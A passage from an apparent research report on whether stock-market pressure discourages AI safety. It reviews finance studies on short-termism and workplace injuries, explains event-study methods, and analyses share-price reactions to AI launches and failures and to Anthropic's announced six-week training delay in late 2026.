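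A developer that goes public may therefore keep its safety researchers busy but move them from open-ended questions to work that helps ship the next product. Bernstein did not study safety research, though, and some of the decline may have come from inventors who had just become rich.

### Injuries and recalls

Workplace injuries offer a more direct test. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration with analysts' earnings forecasts. They focused on companies that exactly met or slightly beat a forecast, because earlier research had shown that these companies are the most likely to have strained to reach it. The sample consisted of 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies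 Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, OHS Insider reports. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated the increase at 5% to 15%. Financial weakness alone does not seem to explain it, because companies that missed their forecasts had lower injury rates than those that narrowly met them. Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance. However, they could not randomly assign companies to earnings pressure, and a rush of late orders could both help a company narrowly meet its forecast and tire its workers.

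If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, removing it should prevent some. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates at American workplaces fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought their listed parent companies and took them off the stock exchange. This fits well with Caskey and Ozel's result, but a buyout also brings new owners, new managers and a lot of debt. Injuries may have fallen because the new owners run factories better.

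Attention from the stock market can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found that companies followed by more financial analysts had fewer injuries. These companies invested more in safety, were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it, and discussed it more often on earnings calls. The effect was stronger in industries with weak unions, which suggests that analysts partly provide the monitoring that strong unions would.

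The two injury studies are compatible. Analysts set the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but they can also ask why so many people are getting hurt. They can ask because injuries leave records that outsiders can compare across companies, and an analyst can treat a bad rate as evidence of poor management. When an AI developer quietly skips tests, analysts have no such record to examine.

Product recalls offer evidence of how much shareholders lose once a safety failure becomes public. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied recalls of drugs and cars and estimated that shareholders lost considerably more than the recall cost the company. Competitors' shares fell too. If that is right, investors mark down a company's shares for lost trust as well as for the cost of repairs, and L_firm, the shareholders' loss from an accident, is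 larger than legal bills alone would suggest. If competitors' shares also fell after an AI accident, developers would have a reason to care about one another's safety.

Later work weakened the evidence on cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalysed the same car recalls, corrected errors in the data and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses. One possible reason is that carmakers recall vehicles so often that investors expect it, whereas a drug recall can permanently end a product's sales. A catastrophic AI failure would be more like a drug recall, but both kinds of recall involve harms that a company can survive and for which courts can set damages.

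### The skeptics' case

Investors pay high prices for some companies with little or no profit, which is strong evidence against the view that they care only about the next quarter. Jensen pointed to Genentech, a biotechnology company that commanded a high price in the 1980s while it spent heavily and earned little. Anthropic, which listed at more than a trillion dollars while losing money, is a far larger example. Almost all of that value must come from profits that investors expect years from now.

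*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why even impatient investors can reward patience. If a company announces a good investment that will pay off in ten years, its shares should rise immediately. A trader who plans to sell next week gains as much from that rise as one who plans to hold for ten years. This can fail, for example, because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, which may make long-term projects more expensive to finance.

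Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that critics have made the same complaint for decades. If they had been right in 1980, American companies should have run short of good products and profits long ago, but profits were near record highs when Kaplan wrote. Stein's paper cites a 1985 book with a similar argument, which looked weaker after Japan's long slump began about five years later. The book credited the success of Japanese companies partly to their freedom from shareholders, based on a survey in which Japanese executives ranked a rising share price last among nine goals.

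Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a broader version of the argument in *Missing the Target* (2022). He accepts that some companies are short-sighted but doubts that this does much harm to the economy as a whole, since other companies and private investors can take up the projects they neglect. He also notes that the most valuable listed companies include technology firms known for long-term investment. His Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk is more concerned about the remedy of protecting managers from shareholders, because it also protects lazy and incompetent managers, and managers have an obvious interest in calling all criticism short-sighted. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang studied about 2,000 interventions by activist hedge funds, which buy shares and press for changes, and found no decline in the companies' operating performance over the next five years.

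Stein responds to the Genentech example by arguing that the pressure depends on how much investors learn from current profits, which is little when a company's future rests on a product it hasn't yet developed. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." If *a* falls from one half to one twentieth in the example above, the return the manager demands from a hidden investment falls from 45% to about 19%.

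The skeptics have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether stock markets make large technology companies neglect the distant future. The studies that find short-termism mostly find modest effects, and Asker and colleagues' result disappears among the biggest companies. A short delay should also matter little to patient investors. If every future profit of a company worth $1.1 trillion arrived six weeks late, and investors required a return of 10% a year, the company would lose only about 1.1% of its value, or $12 billion.

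But the skeptics are defending the market's treatment of shareholders, and investors' patience doesn't protect the other people an accident would harm. It can even make matters worse. If investors value a developer mainly for the chance that it will dominate its industry in 2035, they may forgive a six-week delay but still panic that a rival will use it to get permanently ahead.

### From injuries to AI accidents

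Managers at frontier developers may target something other than quarterly earnings. Investors who learn little from a developer's profits will look for other signs of its future, such as revenue growth, the number of corporate customers, or how its latest model compares with a competitor's. Stein's reasoning applies to any such sign that managers can improve by cutting something investors can't see. A developer in that position would be tempted to release a model before a competitor's announcement, or to loosen a safeguard that irritates customers, even while investors accept its enormous losses.

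The injury research applies best to harms that AI systems cause often. Customers complain when a model leaks their data or deletes their files, and security researchers count the flaws they find. A developer could publish these figures in a form that analysts can compare, and Bradley and colleagues' results suggest that analysts might then press it to improve. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that the developer might still compromise safety in a quarter when it would otherwise narrowly miss earnings forecasts.

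Catastrophic harms are different because they are so rare. Suppose that six developers each run a 5% risk of disaster every year when they could run a 2% risk. If the risks are independent, there is still about a one-in-five chance that all six get through five years without a disaster. In that case, investors and managers would see the same clean record they would expect from careful developers. When a factory skimps on maintenance, injuries and insurance bills may rise within a year, which gives its owners some reason to stop. When an AI developer skimps on testing, the only visible effect for a long time may be faster releases.

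Managers of AI companies have a personal incentive for safety that factory managers lack. The executives in Caskey and Ozel's sample were unlikely to be injured themselves, whereas an AI developer's leaders and their families would be among the victims of the worst accidents they warn about. This should make them more careful than their shareholders would like, provided that they believe the risk is real and don't expect a less careful competitor to build the same system anyway.

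## How share prices respond to AI announcements

Before announcing a decision, managers who worry about the share price have to guess how investors will react. They can look at past reactions, but the raw change in a share price can mislead because prices move every day for many reasons. Economists use a method called an event study to isolate the effect of one piece of news. They have applied it to ChatGPT's release, later model launches and companies' AI failures, but hardly at all to decisions to hold a model back.

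### How an event study works

An event study starts from the moment investors could first act on the news. If a company announces something at 6 p.m., after the exchange closes, the reaction appears in the next trading day's return. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which tests how well language models predict reactions to company reports, follows this rule by matching reports that arrive before the close with that day's return and later reports with the next trading day's.

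The researcher then estimates the normal return, which is what the share would have earned that day without the news. The simplest estimate is the share's average return over the past year. Most studies use the market model instead:

R = a + b × R_m

R is the share's return on a given day and R_m is the return of the whole market. The constant a is the share's typical return on a day when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. If b is 1.5, a 1% fall in the market usually comes with a 1.5% fall in the share. Researchers estimate a and b from about a year of earlier trading, leaving out the last few weeks before the announcement in case rumors had already affected the price. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of eligibility for stock indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event.

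The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Suppose that a is zero, b is 1.5, the market falls 1% and the share falls 5%. The normal return is −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −3.5%. If investors may need several days to digest the news, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns over a window of days to get a cumulative abnormal return.

An abnormal return is informative only when compared with the share's ordinary variation. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, a one-day fall of 3.5% is 1.75 standard deviations, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require to rule out chance. A fall of the same size is harder to distinguish from chance over a longer window, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 6.6% over 11 days.

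This matters for safety delays because their direct cost may be small. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost 1.1% of the company's value. No event study could detect a loss of that size from one announcement by a company whose shares vary by 2% a day. Averaging over many announcements reduces the noise, but with 13 independent announcements, a true average loss of 1.1% would have only about an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 26.

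### Where event studies go wrong

News often leaks before an AI announcement. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. In Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields around 30 model releases, yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Researchers can start the measurement window earlier to include the effect of leaks, but a longer window also includes more unrelated price movements. After Andrews and Farboodi correct for having tested many bonds, their main result holds for the 15 trading days on either side of a release but not for 30.

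Other news can also fall inside the window. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Averaging over many releases reduces this problem if the timing of the other news is unrelated to the releases. Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and calculated the change in yields around each set to judge how large a change chance alone could produce. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one, two or three releases at a time. Yields still fell around releases that had brought forward forecasts of general AI, but the result was no longer statistically significant when some combinations of two or three releases were left out.

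The choice of model releases can determine the result. Almost all the models in that study were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. The average change across all 47 releases was close to zero.

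A company's news can also distort the benchmark. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Intel, which in July 2020 disclosed long delays in its next generation of chip technology. Intel's shares fell sharply, while those of its competitor AMD rose by about 17%. If AMD made up a tenth of the industry index, its rise alone would lift the index by 1.7%. The model would then predict too high a return for Intel and overstate how much the news hurt its shares. The problem is worse with AI, because one developer's news can move chipmakers, software companies and the whole market at once.

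Newly listed companies have too little price history for a reliable estimate of a and b. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) leaves out any share with fewer than 70 days of earlier returns. Anthropic's shares had been trading for six days when it announced its delay in November 2026. Researchers sometimes use estimates from similar companies instead, but no other listed company was in quite the same business.

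People tend to study and remember the announcements after which prices moved. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of −21% for five American financial companies that had AI incidents. One or two collapses in share price can produce such an average in a sample of five, and an ordinary AI mistake seems unlikely to reduce a bank's value by a fifth.

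### ChatGPT's release

OpenAI had no listed shares when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers looked at how the news affected other companies' shares. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of the work at each American company generative AI could affect. It then calculated that a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed gained 5% in two weeks. A 2024 revision of the paper put the gain at 0.44% a day.

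The gain was larger among companies with a lot of data. Eisfeldt and colleagues infer from the companies' later hiring and profits that investors expected AI to replace some of the companies' labor. This evidence suggests that investors quickly rewarded companies that stood to benefit from AI.

Ceccarelli and Wang used the same event to test whether investors also worried about harm. They compared companies by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release, assuming that well-rated companies would handle AI more responsibly. From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the worst-rated fifth had a cumulative abnormal return of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The relationship was much stronger at companies with high exposure to AI. Data privacy and security was among the rating components most clearly linked to returns.

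Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a higher return for bearing a risk of rare disasters, and option prices support this. After the release, options that insure against a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for badly rated companies. Analysts' earnings forecasts for these companies changed no differently from those for well-rated ones.

This study comes closer than any other research to showing that stock markets reward care with AI. But it leaves out technology companies, so it concerns businesses that use AI, and an ESG rating measures general conduct rather than any decision about a model. The study also covers the same two weeks for every company, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, although Ceccarelli and Wang adjust their tests for the way shares move together. The window ended on 14 December 2022, the day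 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

A second test used the surprise removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, which press reports linked to disagreements over safety. Badly rated companies again did worse, though by a smaller margin. The worst-rated fifth trailed the middle fifth by 0.8 percentage points over three days, slightly short of conventional statistical significance. The link between ratings and returns was again stronger where exposure to AI was high.

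Over a longer period, the badly rated companies earned higher returns. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated fifth and shorted the best-rated fifth earned about 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang treat this as the extra return that investors required for the risk. Their theory is coherent, but it leaves open how much a manager would mind a bad rating, since shareholders who accepted the risk did very well.

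### Model launches and AI investments

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. It identifies companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. Around releases by frontier developers, these shares outperformed those least exposed to AI growth by 1.7% over five days. After an adjustment for other known patterns in share returns, the difference was 0.9% and statistically weaker. Releases of less advanced models were followed by a smaller response.

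Investors therefore seem to distinguish a frontier model from an ordinary one, which gives developers a reason to reach the frontier first. But much of the exposed companies' advantage built up in weeks without a frontier release. When Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to the S&P 500 index and the chipmaker Nvidia, both mostly moved around releases as they did around randomly chosen dates, so an average release does not seem to have changed either price much.

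If people buy AI shares partly as insurance, as in Chen's model, a frightening advance could push up the price of those shares. A price rise after a release therefore does not necessarily mean that investors welcomed the news.

Some launches reduce the value of other companies. Johannesson and colleagues recount that shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026, when Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports a small event study of 31 companies around similar news early that year. After one event on 24 February, trading volume roughly doubled both at service companies whose work AI agents might replace and at companies in a comparison group, but the sharpest price falls were among the service companies. Investors apparently judged each company's business instead of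 selling everything connected with AI.

Announcing an investment in AI has had less effect. Kurter and Bhatti's *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* studied 138 such announcements by 53 of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange between 2019 and 2023. The average gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### AI failures and news about risk

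*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, with larger falls at smaller companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect on company value, followed in order by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

The results suggest that investors mark down a company's shares after some AI failures, which gives managers a financial reason to prevent them. Less encouragingly, investors seem to react more to wrong answers than to unfairness. A chatbot that gives wrong answers threatens sales directly, while an unfair one may mostly harm people who are not its customers, so this fits the idea that shareholders respond to their own losses and not to society's. A company could therefore satisfy investors by improving accuracy while neglecting other dangers.

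Event studies of AI incidents are hard to do well because investors may hear about a harm only after it has begun. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors, dates each incident from the start of the harm where the records allow. That is sensible for checking disclosures but would make an event study unreliable. A biased hiring program, for example, might run for two years before a newspaper reports it, and the share price could hardly react until then.

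In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) measured the flow of news rather than dating single incidents. She collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025, sorted their topics into categories of risk, and tested whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned unusual returns. Only the category labeled misinformation gave a reliable result. Shares that tended to rise with this news earned about half a percentage point more per month than shares that did not.

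The misinformation measure's label is misleading, though, because its peaks mostly came from news about policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets this to mean that some companies benefit when AI policy becomes clearer, and that investors want a higher return for holding their shares because those shares do badly when policy is uncertain. If so, investors care about the rules for AI, but it remains unclear whether they want strict ones. Shen could not get a usable measure from the articles for the category that covers AI system safety and failures, and so could not test whether investors price that risk.

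### Alphabet and the Bard error

In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with a discovery made by an observatory in Chile. After Reuters reported the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 8%, or roughly $100 billion in value, according to Fortune (2023). If the standard deviation of Alphabet's daily abnormal return was 2%, that would be a fall of about four standard deviations. Chance is a poor explanation for a fall that large, but the cause is still uncertain.

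Alphabet's shares fell on Wednesday, although the advertisement showing the chatbot's mistake had been public since Monday. The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023) reports that a Google presentation that day had also disappointed investors, who feared that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Daily prices cannot separate the effect of the mistake from that of the presentation.

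Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about astronomy. Investors plausibly took the error as evidence about whether Google could defend its search business, since the error itself was too minor to explain the loss. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) places it in the context of a race between technology companies to get AI products to market. Managers could conclude that they should check a product more carefully before showing it, or that they should release something impressive before a competitor does. Even the first conclusion concerns mistakes that customers can see, so it gives managers little reason to spend months testing for a danger that may never become public.

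Fortune also noted errors in Microsoft's demonstration of its own AI search engine that month. People rarely cite that case as a lesson about share prices, an example of how they come to treat memorable falls as typical of AI mistakes.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls the largest one-day loss of value by any American company up to then. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported that day that investors feared a cheap Chinese model would threaten the American lead. It also reported steep falls at other companies that supply AI developers, including the chipmakers Broadcom and TSMC.

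The case shows why these price reactions are hard to measure. A three-day window around the release would have missed the fall. Comparing Nvidia with the main index of semiconductor companies, which fell 9.1%, would leave an abnormal return of only about −8%. That understates the effect of the news, because Nvidia belongs to the index and the other chipmakers were falling for the same reason.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the reaction to R1 with the reaction to a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6% after K3's release, while those of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that competes more directly with Kimi's maker, fell by 35.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop advanced models but have other large businesses, lost little. The figures include the effects of other news, and the paper warns against treating them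 as the effect of either release.

Even so, the pattern is plausible, and it matters for Anthropic, which, like Zhipu, has no large business outside AI. During a safety delay, its shareholders may watch rival labs at least as closely as they watch the safety work the delay is for.

### Competition and caution

Investors care about a company's position against its rivals, so a safety delay, which gives competitors time, is more likely to lower its share price. This does not show how far the price would fall. DeepSeek's model led investors to reconsider how much computing power the whole industry would need for years, and holding back one model for six weeks would change their expectations much less.

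When Intel announced a delay to its new chips in 2020, its share price fell and its competitor's rose. Intel had not chosen the delay, which showed investors that it could not make the chips on time and did not reduce any risk. Delaying an AI release for safety can send investors a more favorable signal and may avert an accident, so the developer's shares could fall by less than Intel's, or rise.

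Share price reactions to failures help to estimate what shareholders lose when something goes wrong, but not how much a precaution lowers the chance of failure.

For years, almost no data could have answered the question directly. OpenAI had no listed shares when it held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. Google's parent, Alphabet, was listed, but its share price might not have revealed investors' reaction to a similar decision. If a delayed model accounted for 5% of Alphabet's value and the delay reduced the model's worth by a tenth, Alphabet would lose 0.5% of its value, a quarter of one day's ordinary variation in the earlier example. An event study would probably detect no effect even if investors disliked the decision.

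Managers have to decide without waiting for better data. They are more likely to remember the $100 billion Alphabet lost in market value than the average reaction to 30 quiet releases, so they may overestimate how harshly investors would punish them for falling behind.

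## How markets responded to safety delays and pauses in 2026

Anthropic announced a safety delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. For the first time, investors could respond to such a decision by trading shares in a company whose only business was frontier AI. The shares closed 15.9% higher. If the announcement caused that rise, managers have much less to fear from investors than the market reactions to Alphabet and Intel suggest. But several other factors could have caused it, and some were already moving the price before anyone had read the news.

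### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay near the end of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on AI policy. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. The extra time was mainly for protecting the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage.

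Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Another 100 or more, including several senior leaders, are to follow. A training run that starts six weeks late can still finish, but if these engineers never return to building models, every later model will take longer too.

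Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, arguing that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

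Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on the later stages of training them anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. Outsiders, including shareholders, can't settle the question.

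Some investors may also have known about the delay already. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported, from the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, that the company had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. This is very likely the same delay. Anyone who had read the prospectus closely knew about it by 19 November, but many buyers may have missed it among the tens of thousands of words on risk. The January date, the staff transfers and the policy proposals were new on 30 November, so that day's price change can measure only the response to these and to the wider publicity.

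### The price through the day

The essay was public by 9:07 a.m. in New York, when Axios posted the first version of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). By the time the exchange opened at 9:30, the shares had been rising for hours in thin premarket trading.

| Time in New York, 30 November | Price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close (27 November) | $91.88 | |
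| 4:20 a.m. | $95.47 | +3.9% |
| 8:42 a.m. | about $95.37 | +3.8%, after a peak above 6% |
| 9:07 a.m. | | Axios reports the essay |
| 9:30 a.m., first trade | $96.63 | +5.2% |
| Early afternoon | $102.32 | +11.4% |
| 4:00 p.m., close | $106.45 | +15.9% |

The two premarket prices come from the Chinese financial news sites 金融界 (*Anthropic盘前涨近4%，消息称其11月年度经常性收入超预期*, 2026) and 每日经济新闻 (*Anthropic美股盘前涨幅收窄至3.8%*, 2026). The opening and afternoon prices come from EconoTimes (*Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal*, 2026), and the close comes from Ortutay. Nolan's figure of roughly 7% at the open probably describes the first minutes of trading, since the first trade was up only 5.2%.

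About a quarter of the day's $14.57 gain therefore came before Axios reported the essay. The shares rose about 1.3% between the last of those premarket prices and the first trade after the open. Most of the gain came later, during the six and a half hours of regular trading.

The short interval around the essay is the most useful part of the day because other news had less time to interfere. The 1.3% change doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, since the premarket gain had already swung from 4% to more than 6% and back that morning. But it is hard to reconcile with alarm. If investors had thought the delay destroyed a tenth of Anthropic's value, some would have sold before or at the open, and the first trade would have been well below $95.

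The slow climb afterward is harder to interpret. The longer it went on, the less likely it is that the delay was the main cause, because a headline about a delay takes seconds to read and professional traders compete to act on such headlines first. Still, investors may have needed time to read more than 4,000 words and decide what they thought.

### The event study

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) puts the Nasdaq Composite's gain on 30 November at 1.45%. If Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with that index, so that b is 1, the abnormal return is

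15.86% − 1.45% = 14.41%.

Nobody could know the true value of b after so few days of trading, but its value makes little difference here because the market hardly moved. The abnormal return would be 13.0% if b were 2 and 11.5% if b were 3.

It is hard to tell whether a 14.4% move is unusual for this share, because Anthropic had traded for only six sessions before the announcement and its price had swung widely. *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and were down to $84.01 early the next morning.

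| Date | Closing price | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day of trading, after a sale at $83 |
| 24 November | about $81 | Press report that staff feared releasing the strongest models |
| 25 November | $82.79 | Rally in AI shares |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Addition to MSCI's share indexes approaching |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Amodei's essay |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Third straight gain since the essay |

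MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the shares rose for six straight trading days through 3 December, ending nearly 50% above their lowest close. That implies a low of about $81 on 24 November.

These prices allow a rough estimate of the share's ordinary variation. If the fall from $97.17 to $81 took place in three equal steps of about 6%, the calmest path possible, then including the gains of about 2% on 25 November and 11% on 27 November gives a typical daily move of 6.8%. The abnormal return on 30 November was 2.1 times as large, which is below the appropriate threshold for statistical significance of about 2.6. That threshold is higher than the usual 1.96 because an estimate based on only five daily changes could easily be too low. To pass it, Anthropic's shares would have had to gain more than 17% beyond the market's rise.

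The estimate has faults in both directions. The real path was probably less even than three equal steps, which would make 30 November look more ordinary. But some of the earlier falls were market-wide, and removing them would make that day stand out more. A cruder test avoids both problems. Even if 30 November had the largest of the six daily changes since the first close, there was a one-in-six chance of the largest landing on that day by luck.

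Trading over the following days suggests that the essay explains only part of the rise in Anthropic's shares. They gained another 13.7% over the three sessions after the essay. On 2 December they rose 6.1% from their opening price, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic (ANT) Climbs 6.1% Intraday With No Company News to Explain It* (2026) reported no company news behind the move. The shares gained roughly $40 between 24 November and 3 December, and less than $15 of that came on the day of the essay.

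### What else was moving the shares

Before dawn on 30 November, 金融界 linked the early gain in Anthropic's shares to rumors that the company's November sales had beaten expectations, which Jukan, who publishes technology leaks, had posted about on the social network X. It also quoted a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu that Anthropic's annualized recurring revenue, a month's subscription-type sales scaled up to a year, would grow by about 10% in November from $81 billion at the end of October. If investors value Anthropic in proportion to its sales, sales 4% above their forecasts would justify a 4% higher share price, which is about what the shares had gained by 8:42. Sales would have had to beat forecasts by much more to explain the whole day's move.

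A second cause was buying by index funds. MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its large-company indexes after the close on 30 November (EconoTimes, *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*, 2026). Funds that copy an index have to buy a new member whatever they think of its safety policy, and they tend to buy close to the moment of the change so that their returns match the index. Buyers in the offering had taken less than a tenth of Anthropic's shares, and restrictions kept many of the others off the market, so compulsory buying could raise the price a lot. The shares rose another 4% between early afternoon and the close, when such buying would be heaviest.

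But MSCI had published its plan ten days earlier. Traders could have bought in advance to sell to the funds at the close, and the 11% gain on the previous trading day, 27 November, may partly reflect that. If index buying had raised the price only for an afternoon, the price should have fallen once the funds had finished, but the shares closed higher on each of the next three days.

AI-related companies were also recovering from a severe slump. Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November, taking its loss since early October to 47.5% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). On 30 November, the data storage companies Seagate and Western Digital each gained more than 10%, and the memory chip maker Micron gained 6.7%. Seagate was already up more than 7% in premarket trading (每日经济新闻). A simple average of seven storage and chip companies rose 5.4% that day. Measured against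 that average, Anthropic's abnormal return falls from 14.4% to 10.4%.

That comparison may remove too much if Anthropic's news lifted the other companies, though there is no obvious reason it would have. A developer that trains its next model later also needs chips and storage later, so a strong reaction to the slowdown itself should have lowered suppliers' share prices. Their gains suggest that investors either expected demand for equipment to hold up or were reacting to something else.

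Another possible explanation for Monday's rise in the shares is the weekend's rumors that Anthropic had learned to break widely used encryption, which turned out to have some basis. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, which compares news coverage of the essay, Anthropic announced on 1 December a method against a type of encryption meant to withstand even quantum computers, but said it posed no practical threat to today's systems. Experts told the Financial Times that the computing power required would be "galactic". The shares didn't drop after this news, as they should have if excitement about a usable code-breaking tool had driven them up. This counts against the explanation, although investors may have been impressed by the mathematics anyway.

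### What investors may have made of the delay

Suppose, despite all this, that the essay caused the whole abnormal return. The simplest explanation would be that investors approve of caution because it protects them from an accident. The earlier formula for the change in a company's value shows how much they would have to believe. Shareholders can lose at most the entire value of the company, and six weeks' postponement of every future profit costs about 1.1% of that value. For the shares to gain 14.4% from safety alone, the delay would have to lower the probability of total ruin by

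14.4 + 1.1 = 15.5 percentage points.

The direct value of avoiding accidents could explain a gain of one or two percent, but surely not the whole 14.4%. For it to explain the whole gain, investors would have had to think on Friday that Anthropic faced at least a 15.5% chance of being wiped out, and on Monday that six weeks of work would remove that risk. No one who believed the risk was that high on Friday would have paid $91.88 for a share without expecting enormous profits if the company survived. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

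Caution might also raise a company's value by improving its reputation. Amodei argues in the essay that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic. He thinks these practices sometimes attract customers too. Anthropic's reputation needed some repair. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. If the delay keeps some valued researchers from leaving, shareholders benefit, but that benefit would have to be huge to add more than $170 billion to the company's value in a day.

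Investors may have taken the tighter security as a sign that the next model would be extraordinary, which could explain the size of the rise in the shares. They had other reasons to think so. Ortutay notes that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If so, the shares rose despite the safety delay, and a company that delayed a disappointing model would not see a similar rise. Worse, managers would have a reason to announce alarming capabilities along with their precautions.

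Investors may instead have regarded six weeks as trivial. A cost of 1.1% is about $1 a share, and the price had ranged over $8 by early afternoon, so a loss of that size could have gone unnoticed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. By that standard, investors have not yet had to price the kind of delay that would matter most. If every future profit arrived a year late, Anthropic would lose about 9% of its value even if no customers left.

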